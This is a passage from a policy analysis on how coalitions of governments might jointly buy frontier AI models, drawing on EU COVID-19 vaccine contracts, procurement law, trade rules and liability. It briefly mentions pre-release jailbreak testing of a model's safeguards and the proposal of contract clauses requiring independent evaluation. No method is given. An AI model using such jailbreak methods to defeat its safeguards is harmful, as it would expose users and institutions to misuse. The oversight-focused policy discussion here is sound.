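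The UK's institute had examined an earlier Mythos model in April. The two cases involve different models and perhaps different kinds of access, so they don't show exactly how far behind the EU was. But the UK, which had an established testing team, saw a Mythos model first, so as with the vaccine contracts, the larger market did not get better treatment.

Cost also seems unlikely to explain the delay. Once Anthropic had prepared secure access for its first partners, adding one more agency should have been cheap. If it cost €1 million a year, a single government whose contract earned the developer €5 million in profit would have had enough leverage by itself. If ENISA waited because of US restrictions, security checks or disagreements over conditions, a bigger joint order might not have shortened the wait.

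A shared test could still help countries that are neither large customers nor expert testers, such as Portugal or New Zealand, because they would not have to wait separately for access to an unreleased model.

### What have governments demanded together?

Governments have also made joint requests without offering to buy anything. The interior and security ministers of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States) met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), commits them to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which model features might call for closer government scrutiny and compared lessons from national exercises on AI emergencies.

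The communiqué's wording on access would be difficult to enforce. It names no developer or deadline, and "timely" could mean a week before release or three months after. The United States accepted the wording about two months after cutting off foreign users, but did not promise to exempt its four partners from any future order. Those partners can still quote the communiqué as a commitment if the United States restricts access again.

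The signatories of the joint statement that Norway and Finland led in September asked for more. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts leaders and ministers from 21 countries, plus the European Commission, while Chatham House counted 20 countries. The other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore.

They want mandatory testing before a model's launch, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available to countries in every region. They ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

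This is close to what a safety-minded buying coalition would ask for, and several signatories would be well suited to join one. Agreeing on a common demand can be slow, and they have already done some of that work. But the three demands don't include a promise to stop buying from a developer that refuses, so a developer that ignored them would lose no sales unless governments later passed a law or changed their contracts.

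The signatories could make that change together by requiring an independent test in their next AI contracts. But the UK, the United States, China, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the group lacks several large public buyers and the home countries of the leading developers.

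## How far does the vaccine precedent carry over to frontier AI?

On most points, a coalition buying frontier AI would be in a weaker position than the EU was when it bought COVID-19 vaccines. Developers need governments' money less than vaccine manufacturers did, and the US government can cut off access to the leading models. But the coalition's members could usually wait longer, and they would not have to pay for the product before it existed.

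| | COVID-19 vaccines | Frontier AI | Effect on an AI coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Governments were almost the only buyers | Most revenue comes from private customers | Weaker, but members can wait |
| Product | A fixed dose, used once | A service that changes and creates dependence | Stronger at first, weaker later |
| Supply | Factories couldn't make enough | Computing capacity is short, but a coalition needs little | Easier to serve, and easier to replace |
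| Quality | A regulator approved each vaccine | No equivalent body certifies a model as safe | Weaker |
| Home government | Several governments could hold back doses | Washington can cut off the leading models | Much weaker |
| Alternatives | Rival vaccines from several countries | The closest substitutes are American | Weaker for the hardest tasks |

### Who else is buying?

A vaccine manufacturer that failed to agree terms with the EU's 27 governments had almost no other way to sell to their 450 million residents, whereas an AI developer in the same position could still sell to banks, software companies and the public in all of those countries.

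A fast-growing developer can also replace a lost customer quickly. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, report that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion in the first. A coalition that spent $1 billion a year with the company would account for $250 million a quarter. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at that rate, new business would replace the coalition's spending in about four days.

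Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that Anthropic still relies heavily on federal contracts. That is hard to reconcile with its revenue, since its Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Bove's other explanation for the company's caution towards Washington is more convincing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and open hostility with the government could have disrupted the sale. A coalition that publicly abandoned a purchase over safety might also worry investors, which would give it more influence than its spending alone would.

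An AI coalition can delay a purchase more easily than the EU could with vaccines. Governments could not credibly threaten to go without vaccines while people were dying, but most ministries could use an older model for another six months. Cyber defence is an exception, because attackers may get a more capable model before defenders do.

### What changes after signature?

A vaccine manufacturer could not alter or take back a dose after delivering it, but an AI developer can change both the model and the conditions of use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), when the company released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. The rule may well have made the model safer, but a government that had negotiated immediate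 deletion for an older model might have had to give up that protection to use the new one. A coalition's terms therefore have to cover later models as well as the one on sale when the contract is signed.

A customer may not notice when the model it uses changes. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that some companies' software automatically adopts a developer's latest model, and recommends checking which model each system calls. A ministry with the same set-up could move from a tested model to an untested one without anyone deciding to.

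How dependent ministries become is open to dispute. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe changing developers as a configuration change, because the software just sends text to a different model and gets text back. That may be true for a ministry that uses AI to draft letters. But the National Law Review article lists what a company should review before switching, including its data restrictions, testing procedures and any sector rules. A ministry that has built its benefits system around one model could need months for such a review.

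Paying by the month lets the coalition stop paying a developer that breaks its promises, whereas the EU paid vaccine manufacturers more than €2.55 billion in advance. The coalition is also less likely to end up with a surplus like Romania's 29 million unwanted doses if it pays for use instead of committing to a fixed volume. However, governments can lose access to a hosted model the same day a developer withdraws it, while they can still use stored vaccines after a manufacturer stops supplying them.

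### Can the supplier deliver?

AI developers also face a shortage, which Garicano and Saa-Requejo trace to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips. AI processors took 9% of the output of one of its leading production processes in 2025, and they cite a forecast that this share will rise to 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Europe is badly placed to compete for these chips. According to Dada, it hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with more than 75% in the United States, and chips are so scarce that they go first to American buyers with confirmed orders.

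Even so, the shortage is less likely to leave a coalition without service. In early 2021 the EU wanted enough doses for most of its population at the same time as everyone else. A coalition that provides 1.5% of a developer's revenue probably needs a similarly small share of the developer's computers, and the developer can reassign computers much faster than a manufacturer can build a vaccine plant. The drawback for the coalition is that other customers would readily take its share if it left.

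A coalition could not get priority by paying for new capacity, as the UK tried to do with vaccines. Garicano and Saa-Requejo put the four largest cloud companies' expected investment in 2026 at $665 billion. A down payment as large as the EU's for vaccines would add less than 0.5% to that.

The vaccine scheme is a better model when a developer chooses to ration access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, had to wait three months for Mythos 5. A coalition could ask the developer to give one agency in each member country access on the same day, much as Malta and Germany could claim doses from the same contracts.

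### Who decides whether the product works?

The EU's medicines regulator examined trial data before it recommended a vaccine for approval, so contracts could tie payment to a decision that neither the buyers nor the manufacturer controlled. Neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to get a regulator's safety certification before releasing a frontier model.

The dispute over Fable 5 illustrates the problem. Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get around the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The government then ordered the company to suspend foreign access, apparently because of a narrower method. Anthropic says this method revealed only minor software flaws that other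 public models could also find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the method's significance, but there was no published pass mark to settle the argument, and the US government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter.

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a contract requiring this would not help. Bove reports that after Anthropic regained permission to sell the model abroad, it proposed developing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A coalition could refer to such a scale in its contracts, but it would want its own experts to help design the scale, since all four companies sell AI models or access to them.

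For now, it is easier to tie payment to steps that both sides can verify. The contract could require the developer to give evaluators access by a set date, for a set number of days and without the usual safeguards. It could also require the developer to reply to their findings in writing. The governments could withhold part of the price until the developer does both.

The withheld sum has to be large enough to make refusing the test more expensive for the developer than running it. Suppose the six governments in the earlier example withhold 10% of their €120 million, or €12 million, and the test costs the developer €20 million. If the developer loses nothing else by refusing, it saves €8 million by skipping the test. The governments would have to withhold more than €20 million, or over a sixth of the price.

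Paying only if the model passes an evaluation is harder. The developer would worry that governments might fail a good model to escape a contract they had come to regret, as Poland did its vaccine order. Naming an independent evaluator and a pass mark in advance would reduce this risk. But each pass would cover only the version tested, whereas a vaccine's approval covered millions of doses made to the same specification.

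### What can the supplier's government do?

Governments also interfered with vaccine supplies. The United States could put its own orders first under the Defense Production Act. From the end of January 2021, manufacturers with EU contracts needed permission to export doses from the EU. In March, Italy refused permission to export about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia.

Governments could use these powers against one another because many countries made vaccines. The EU could hold back doses made on its territory if another government held back its own. It has no comparable AI model to withhold. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need, but refusing to export them would start a trade dispute that no purchasing agency could manage.

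Washington's power over AI models is also more complete. The June 2026 order covered all foreign nationals, even those working for Anthropic in the United States, and the company responded by switching off both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. British officials had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but the order made no exception for them. When the US government eased the restrictions, a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first.

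Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the US government acted on a domestic cybersecurity concern and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. If so, the threat of lost foreign sales would have had little influence on the initial decision, no matter how many governments had joined the coalition. It might still have made Anthropic push harder to get the order lifted.

Suppliers can't promise to disobey such an order, but they can promise immediate notice, a refund and help moving to another model. Falling back to an older model would have worked in June, because the order left Anthropic's other models available.

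The United States could also try to split the coalition. Leicht discusses this danger for countries jointly building their own frontier model, and suggests that the United States might offer a close ally such as the UK large data centres and exemptions from export controls. Those would be worth far more than the discounts a developer could offer in a side deal. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money and other resources at the start, in a form they cannot take back if they leave.

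Moving the computers to Europe would not end American control either. In November the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that allied data centres can still use American chips, but suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. A European data centre that refuses to give information about its customers may therefore struggle to buy the chips.

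### Where else could a coalition go?

Switching from one American developer to another protects a coalition against a high price or an order aimed at a single company, but not against a general restriction on foreign users. To guard against that restriction, the coalition needs a model it can run without the developer's cooperation.

Open-weight models come closest. Governments can test them without permission and keep running copies they have downloaded. They are also cheap. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. In their view, open-weight models limit how much frontier developers can charge.

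Whether these models are good enough depends on the work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that uses AI to detect fraud. A better model would help somewhat, but officials would still have to legally justify every adverse decision and handle appeals. The best model may matter much more for finding weaknesses in government networks. The gap may also be growing. A commenter on the essay, who co-wrote an earlier proposal for a shared European AI laboratory, cites American government tests as evidence that Chinese open models are falling further behind.

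A coalition could threaten to move its routine work to an open model and keep the American one for the hardest tasks. In the six-government example, the developer's total profit is €30 million and the test costs €20 million, so refusing the test would cost the developer more than accepting it only if the coalition could move more than two-thirds of its spending. The governments would also have to provide their own monitoring and safeguards, and they would have no right to test the open model before its release.

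To keep such an alternative available, Garicano and Saa-Requejo want middle powers to fund a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier. The EU has begun something similar. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The model's size does not guarantee that it will perform as well as American models. *Sovereign Compute* (2026), from the newsletter AI Central, reports that the consortium will receive up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for one year.

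Europe's private developers are a limited alternative for now. France's Mistral plans to develop computing capacity with ASML, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), but Leicht judges that no developer outside the United States and China, including Mistral, has come close to the frontier. Foreign companies may also buy European suppliers, as Canada's Cohere did with Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026, according to AI Central.

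The European Future AI Lab, announced in Paris on 2 December 2026, sounds like a more direct answer. The French presidency's launch statement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as its founders. But the "over €1 billion" in the headlines is only partly cash. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in a mixture of money, computing time and engineering help. One founding partner is AMD, an American chipmaker.

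The seven governments are also considering a contribution of 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would need about 3 million advanced chips and $500 billion over four years. Leicht admits that these figures could be far off, but even if a tenth as many chips were enough, the laboratory would have only about 4% of them.

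The laboratory has different aims in any case. It plans to study models of the physical world, new training methods and simulation, and its founders have not decided how to license the results. It may produce valuable research after it opens in 2027, but a coalition negotiating with OpenAI that year could not credibly threaten to switch to the laboratory's models.

### Are Microsoft and Google better precedents?

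A supporter of joint purchasing could reply that Microsoft and Google are a better comparison than vaccine makers. Like today's AI developers, both companies had mostly private customers, but they still gave Dutch public buyers better data protection terms.

This reply is largely right about bargaining over a supplier's conduct. A coalition should not give up just because it provides only 1.5% of a developer's revenue.

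However, the Dutch buyers had help from data protection law and, in Google's case, a regulator's deadline. A coalition could get similar help from the EU's AI Act where its demands match duties the Act already imposes. It would have to rely more on its own bargaining power to secure testing by its own experts before every release. Microsoft and Google also had enough capacity, so they had more reason to keep a small customer than a developer with a waiting list has.

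The Dutch government also didn't need Washington's permission to examine Office on its own computers. If a coalition won the right to test an unreleased American model, its evaluators would be foreign nationals gaining access to it, which the June order prohibited. The vaccine contracts are the better guide to this risk, as the EU's dispute over AstraZeneca's British plant showed.

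## Which legal instruments would allow governments to buy AI together?

EU governments could run a joint tender for frontier AI under existing law. Two proposals the European Commission published in 2026 would make joint buying easier, but neither is likely to apply before 2028. The UK, Canada and Japan fall outside all of these schemes and would probably have to sign their own contracts with matching terms.

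### What could EU governments use today?

The main law on national purchases is Directive 2014/24, which the European Parliament's research service calls the "classical directive" (EPRS, 2026). Under Article 37, public authorities can buy from or through a central purchasing body. Article 38 covers occasional purchases that two or more authorities make together, and Article 39 covers purchases by authorities in different member states.

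Suppose the six governments in the earlier example are all in the EU and want the Dutch ministry to run a tender for them. They would first sign an agreement on who does what and which country's procurement rules apply. If they chose Dutch rules, a losing bidder would normally complain to a Dutch court. The governments couldn't use the arrangement to escape mandatory rules in their own countries. Each ministry would pay for its own orders.

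The directive doesn't limit joint buying to particular products, so AI services qualify. It also doesn't require anyone to take part or place an order. Any promise not to buy separately would have to come from the governments' own agreement.

Article 168 of the Financial Regulation, which governs the EU institutions' spending, allows the Commission to run a tender with participating countries once they have all signed a joint procurement agreement. The Commission can also buy on the countries' behalf if they give it a mandate. The article isn't limited to one sector, and the Commission may have had it in mind when it mentioned joint procurement of frontier AI in its July action plan.

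Article 168 allows fewer countries to take part than some coalitions would want. Candidates for EU membership and members of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) can join, but only if a treaty provides for this.

Regulation 2022/2371 sets out the EU's permanent scheme for jointly buying medical products, such as vaccines and protective equipment, to counter serious health threats. A coalition couldn't use it to buy general AI services, but an AI agreement could copy part of its procedure. Before a purchase begins, the Commission sets out its proposed conditions, including any limits on separate negotiations, and countries then decide whether to join. With the same step in an AI agreement, every government would know in advance which side deals it was giving up.

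Ordinary tender rules can also help a coalition stick to its demands. Under the 2014 directive, buyers who negotiate with bidders may not negotiate away their own minimum requirements. If the six governments made pre-deployment testing a minimum requirement, they couldn't drop it halfway through in return for a discount. To drop it, they would have to cancel the tender and start again on terms open to every bidder. But the tender would fail if no developer accepted the requirement.

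### How could the Commission buy AI for national authorities?

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would broaden the Commission's role by letting it buy AI systems, software, cloud services and data centre services for national authorities as well as EU institutions. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes this role as "rather unique" in EU procurement law.

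The Commission would first have to sign an agreement with at least two member states. It could then set up a framework agreement or a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic system through which buyers invite approved suppliers to bid for each order. It could also act as a wholesaler, buying services itself and reselling them to national authorities or, in exceptional cases, donating them.

The wholesaler role would give the Commission the most leverage, because it could commit to a fixed quantity. But the Commission would need the money up front and could be left with services that ministries no longer wanted, as Romania was left with unwanted vaccines.

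The Commission would sit on a steering committee with one representative from each participating member state. The committee would propose the purchasing agenda and approve the strategic direction of each tender before its launch. The Commission would choose the procedure, launch the tender and award the contract. A government that wanted pre-deployment testing would therefore have to get that requirement into the founding agreement or the strategic direction. The committee would adopt its own rules of procedure, so it isn't clear whether one country could block a tender that lacked a testing clause.

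Ministries, cities and other public buyers could join even if their national government had not. The steering committee could set objective conditions, such as a minimum purchase, and rules for removing members that broke their obligations. It could also admit, without a treaty, public buyers from EFTA and candidate countries. New members could enter an existing dynamic purchasing system within ten working days, as long as requests to join added no more than 50% to the original estimated quantity. A system planned for €120 million of purchases could take in another €60 million.

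Open membership would bring in more buyers, but the proposed articles don't oblige members to order anything or forbid them to negotiate separately with the same developer. Governments could add both rules to the founding agreement and expel members that broke them. However, expulsion would be a weak penalty for a government that had just obtained a better deal on its own.

Participants would cover the Commission's costs through fees set in advance. The EU budget could initially cover the setup cost, but participants would have to repay it within three years. If the system cost €3 million to set up and €1.2 million a year to run, the six governments would pay €2.2 million a year for the first three years. That is a little under 2% of their €120 million in purchases, which seems affordable if the joint contract gives them a testing right they couldn't get alone.

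Staffing may be a bigger constraint. The European Commission expects to need 25 full-time staff to carry out the whole act, 15 of them reassigned from existing work. The act also covers data centres, cloud sovereignty and a network through which public bodies share computing capacity, so only some of the staff would work on joint purchases. A coalition that wanted to test frontier models would therefore probably have to supply its own evaluators.

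### Would the same act make it harder to buy American AI?

Other parts of the act would favour European suppliers. Public buyers would normally have to use cloud services that store and process data in the EU, with stricter requirements for sensitive work. Eubelius explains that, at the strictest level, the provider must control its entire software supply chain and be free from interference by non-EU countries. An American developer that ran its model on an American cloud could hardly qualify. Buyers could make an exception if no recognised provider could supply the service, but a competitor might challenge that decision.

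Tenders for innovative AI would also have to reward bidders for contributing to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. This criterion is supposed to be secondary and not decide the winner, and the Commission suggests making it worth up to 15 of 120 points. Eubelius objects that 15 points could still decide a close contest. For example, a French bid that trailed an American one by 10 points on everything else would win if it scored 15 on this criterion and the American bid scored zero.

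Member states would also have to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized firms. A large joint contract with OpenAI or Anthropic would make that target harder to reach. The Commission wants to use public demand both to gain buying power and to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. A coalition seeking safety terms from an American developer would have to reconcile those two goals.

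### What would the Public Procurement Act change?

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2014 procurement directives with a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state. An earlier draft made only modest changes to joint buying, though the adopted wording may differ. Under that draft, any public buyer could use any central purchasing body established in the EU, and EU institutions could act as such bodies. Buyers from different countries could still run a joint tender after agreeing on their tasks, the law governing the contract and the body that would hear complaints.

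Greater freedom to negotiate would probably help an AI coalition more. Today, public buyers can negotiate only in certain procedures and circumstances. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the adopted proposal that they could negotiate in every procedure. A coalition could then discuss with several developers how to protect an unreleased model during a test, and settle the details afterwards.

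Under the proposed EU procurement regulation, quality would normally count for at least 30% of a bid's score, according to the Commission press release in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)*. A coalition could require a basic test from every bidder and give extra points for longer access or more technical help.

The new rules would also make contracts easier to update. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that changes worth up to 15% of a contract's initial value would not require a new tender. The governments could therefore add up to €18 million of services to a €120 million contract, for example to include a newer model.

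### When could the proposals become law?

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on both proposals. The target for ending negotiations on the Public Procurement Act is the last quarter of 2027, according to the European Parliament's legislation tracker, *Public Procurement Act* (2026). The law firm Jones Day thinks adoption before late 2027 is unlikely. The act would apply two years after it entered into force, so public buyers probably couldn't use it before late 2029.

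The Cloud and AI Development Act would apply after one year, so if lawmakers adopted it in late 2027, the Commission could start buying AI for national authorities in late 2028. A coalition that wanted a contract sooner would have to use the existing directive or Article 168.

The Critical Medicines Act, which the Commission proposed in 2025, is further along. It would let countries buy important medicines across borders, ask the Commission to buy for them, or buy jointly with the Commission. Negotiators had agreed on the act by the summer of 2026, but it had not yet been published, according to the Commission's draft Public Procurement Act. This suggests that governments will accept the Commission as a buyer in a particular sector. However, medicines are an easier case than AI, because the EU has already bought vaccines jointly and isn't trying to change how the manufacturers develop their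 other products.

### Can buyers demand changes to a developer's general conduct?

EU procurement law requires award criteria and contract conditions to relate to the subject matter of the contract. In its draft of the Public Procurement Act, the European Commission defines the subject matter as the works, services or supplies that a public buyer wants "in view of meeting its needs". The criteria and conditions can cover how a supplier makes a product, even if the method leaves no trace in the product. But the preamble to the 2014 directive rules out demands about a company's general corporate policy.

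The EU's highest court applied this rule to electricity in *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003). An Austrian public buyer had awarded points for renewable electricity that bidders could supply beyond what it expected to use. The court accepted that public buyers could favour renewable electricity, but rejected this criterion because it did not concern the electricity being bought.

By that reasoning, the following clause would probably be lawful:

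> At least 20 working days before making a new model version available under this contract, the supplier shall give the buyers' evaluators access to it and answer their findings in writing.

The clause covers only models that the ministries will use. They need to know, for example, whether someone could trick a model into revealing citizens' files. The tender documents would set out the duty, which would be the same for every bidder. The governments would still have to keep the test proportionate. Twenty days may be reasonable for a model that helps decide benefit claims, but excessive for one that only corrects spelling.

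A broader version is doubtful:

> The supplier shall not release any model to any customer until the buyers' evaluators have approved it.

Such a condition would cover models the ministries never use and sales to customers anywhere in the world. The governments could argue that a dangerous model threatens their networks no matter who buys it. That may be true, but it better supports regulating AI than adding a condition to a purchase of office software.

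The lawful clause could still affect other customers. If the evaluators find a serious weakness and the developer sells the same model to everyone, the developer will probably fix it for everyone, much as Microsoft changed Office for business customers worldwide. But the clause wouldn't stop the developer from releasing the model to the public first and supplying the ministries 20 days later. To get a test before public release, the governments would have to link it to their own needs, for example by arguing that attackers could use the new model against government systems from the day it is released.

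Lawmakers could give buyers more freedom to set contract terms. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that the Public Procurement Act would treat the working conditions of people who carry out a contract as part of the contract's subject matter. A similar provision could cover independent testing of the models behind an AI service. The act would also require buyers to consider risks such as cyberattacks and foreign interference, which would make it easier to justify clauses on how a developer protects the model it supplies.

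### How could the UK, Canada and Japan take part?

While preparing the Cloud and AI Development Act, the European Commission discussed its options with the UK, Japan and Switzerland. Under the proposal, Switzerland could take part in the Commission's purchases because it is an EFTA member. Norway, which helped lead the September statement on controlling frontier models, could also take part. The UK, Canada and Japan could not, because they are neither EFTA members nor candidates for EU membership.

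A treaty could create a common buyer for the allied governments and ban side deals, but negotiating and ratifying it could take years. Using an existing international organisation would be quicker if its mandate allowed it to buy AI. The EU's 2014 procurement directive exempts some purchases made under an agreement between EU and non-EU countries for a joint project, as well as purchases made under an international organisation's own rules.

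Parallel contracts are the more practical option. Each government would sign and pay for its own contract, but they would all agree on common safety terms, hold their tenders at about the same time and use the same evaluators. The UK would buy under its own rules, which have differed from the EU's since the Procurement Act 2023, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

This route doesn't prevent side deals. The EU members also couldn't simply require a developer to offer Canada the same terms, because Canada's contract isn't part of what they are buying. But they could name the UK's AI Security Institute as an evaluator in their own contract. The developer would then have to give the institute access for the joint test even if the UK's separate negotiations failed.

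### What limits do trade rules set?

The EU, the UK, Canada, Japan and the United States have signed the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. For the purchases it covers, each must treat the others' suppliers no worse than its own. A coalition therefore generally couldn't reject OpenAI just for being American. It could require OpenAI and France's Mistral to accept the same test, as long as the requirement served a real need and wasn't designed to favour one of them.

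China has not joined the agreement, so Chinese suppliers have no equivalent right to bid. The European Commission confirms in its questions and answers that public buyers could exclude offers from countries with which the EU has no procurement commitments.

The agreement also bans "offsets", which are conditions that promote local development, such as a demand for investment or technology licences. A coalition therefore couldn't normally require a developer to build a data centre in a member country as a condition of a covered contract. A requirement to store government data locally to protect it may be easier to justify, but the coalition would have to show that protection was the real purpose.

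Governments can depart from the agreement for purchases that are indispensable to national security or defence, and EU law has its own exception for essential security interests. An intelligence agency might use these exceptions to buy an AI model that finds weaknesses in military networks, but an education ministry couldn't use them to buy a chatbot for schools.

A security exception can free governments from parts of procurement law, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to buy for them. National security remains each member state's responsibility, so member states would need their own agreement to buy together. Governments that used the exception would also lose some benefits of an open tender, including competing bids and public scrutiny.

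The table compares the routes. Binding force means how firmly each one commits the members to buying together.

| Instrument | Speed | Membership | Binding force | Fit for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tender under Directive 2014/24 | Available now | Public buyers in the EU and the wider European Economic Area | Depends on the members' agreement | Good for a small group |
| Article 168 of the Financial Regulation | Available now, after a joint agreement | EU institutions and member states; EFTA and candidate countries with a treaty | Depends on the joint agreement | Good if the Commission leads |
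| Regulation 2022/2371 | Available now | EU, EFTA and candidate countries, among others | Can restrict separate negotiations | Poor, because it covers only medical products |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Probably 2028 or later | EU public buyers; those in EFTA and candidate countries with approval | No duty to order unless members add one | Written for AI, but favours European suppliers |
| Public Procurement Act | Probably late 2029 or later | Public buyers in the EU | Depends on the members' agreement | Good, with more room to negotiate |
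| Treaty or international organisation | Probably years for a new treaty | Any country that the members accept | Potentially the strongest | Good for long-term cooperation |
| Parallel contracts with common terms | Available now | Any government | Weak, because each member can settle alone | Most practical for the UK, Canada and Japan |

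## Who should bear the losses if the AI causes harm?

Under the EU's COVID-19 vaccine contracts, people injured by a vaccine could sue the manufacturer, but a member state would usually reimburse the company. A coalition buying AI should not copy this arrangement. AI developers choose when to release a model and can change it afterwards, so they should bear enough of any loss to make precautions worthwhile for them.

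### How the vaccine indemnity worked

EU product liability law makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. An injured person in Italy, for example, would have to prove the harm, the defect and the link between them. The manufacturer could escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. According to the European Court of Auditors, if the claim succeeded, Italy would pay the compensation and the company's legal costs. Eleven member states also had no-fault schemes, which paid without proof that the vaccine had caused the injury. People who accepted that money gave up their right to sue.

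In the first Pfizer contract, as released by the European Commission, the indemnification covered death, injury, illness, property damage and economic losses, including harm from mistakes in storing or giving the vaccine after delivery. Pfizer and BioNTech would run the defence in court, using lawyers the government had approved. They needed the government's consent to settle, which it could not unreasonably refuse. The contract also capped what the companies owed the governments themselves, but the Commission blacked out the amount.

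Governments did not have to pay if the company had caused the harm through wilful misconduct, or if a serious breach of manufacturing rules had made the vaccine defective and regulators had recalled or suspended it as a result. The auditors also list gross negligence as an exception. The visible part of the Pfizer contract doesn't mention it, but the definition of wilful misconduct may cover it. That definition is among the indemnity terms the Commission has fought in court to keep secret.

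Terms varied between manufacturers, but how much is unclear. In a Reuters report carried in the World Economic Forum's *COVID-19* (2020), an unnamed EU official said AstraZeneca would pay claims only up to a limit because it charged just €2.50 a dose. Sanofi, which charged about €10, supposedly got no protection. But according to Rantos, the General Court found broadly similar clauses in all the contracts before it, so the official may have been describing a difference of degree.

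The United States went further and gave manufacturers immunity from lawsuits unless someone could prove wilful misconduct. Injured people could apply to a federal compensation scheme instead, but Fortune (2021) reported that the scheme had accepted only 39 claims, even though it also covered treatments for threats such as Ebola and anthrax.

### Why did governments agree to pay?

In Kyriakides (2020), *Answer given by Ms Kyriakides on behalf of the European Commission*, the health commissioner justified the indemnity as compensation for the risks of developing vaccines unusually fast. Governments wanted that speed, so it was fair for them to carry some of the risk. Insurers would also have struggled to price the risk of rare side effects from a new product that hundreds of millions of people were about to receive.

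The EU probably took longer to reach deals because it offered less protection. Insurance Journal's *COVID-19 Vaccine Makers Expect EU Liability Shield for Unexpected Side-Effects* (2020) reports that officials said the EU's partial legal cover had held up deals. The EU accepted that delay to preserve people's right to sue.

The main objection to indemnifying a company is that it takes less care when someone else pays for its mistakes. *Procurement of Covid-19 vaccines* (Borghetti, Fairgrieve and colleagues, 2021), a short article by ten product liability specialists, describes AstraZeneca's indemnity as covering almost every imaginable defect. They note that insurance can also make a company less careful, but that insurers often monitor risks and insist on precautions. They also worry that people would trust a vaccine less if its maker seemed unwilling to stand behind it.

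They concede that the indemnity may not have cost taxpayers more, because without it manufacturers could have bought insurance and raised their prices. Even so, they would have preferred to leave liability with the manufacturers and set up a well-funded compensation scheme for people with serious side effects.

Many governments saw the indemnity as temporary. Fourteen of the 27 members of the vaccine steering board answered the auditors' survey, and three quarters of those who answered wanted to change the terms once a vaccine had standard rather than conditional approval. The first Pfizer contract limited the indemnity to doses supplied during its initial 24 months, and the parties would have to discuss it again if they renewed the contract.

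### Does the case for an indemnity apply to AI?

Speed of development is a weak reason for governments to bear losses caused by AI. Governments urged manufacturers to compress ten years of vaccine development into one or two, whereas AI developers set their own release dates, largely to stay ahead of competitors. If a developer skips a week of testing to launch before a rival, taxpayers have no reason to cover the resulting losses.

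No regulator certifies frontier models as safe, so safety has to depend more on the developer's liability for harm than it did with vaccines. Liability can also influence the developer for longer, because a model can be monitored, repaired or switched off after delivery.

The argument about insurance is stronger. One flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers have little experience to help them estimate how likely that is. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse unlimited liability.

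Governments should still pay for risks that they create. If a ministry asks for a version with weaker safeguards, or lets a model decide benefit claims against the developer's written advice, the ministry should bear the resulting losses. A government should also bear the losses if one of its evaluators leaks an unreleased model. But the contract should state that passing a government test does not reduce the developer's liability. Otherwise the developer could use the test, which is the coalition's main safety demand, as a defence in court.

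### What do AI developers offer?

OpenAI and Anthropic set much lower limits in their standard business terms. In versions published in 2025, both generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. A government with enough bargaining power may be able to negotiate different terms.

Both companies also promised to defend paying customers against claims that their services infringed someone's copyright or other intellectual property. They excluded some cases, such as when the customer had altered the output or should have known it was infringing. This protection is useful to a ministry that publishes AI-generated text, but it doesn't help if a model exposes tax records or wrongly rejects a benefit claim.

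### What does the law already settle?

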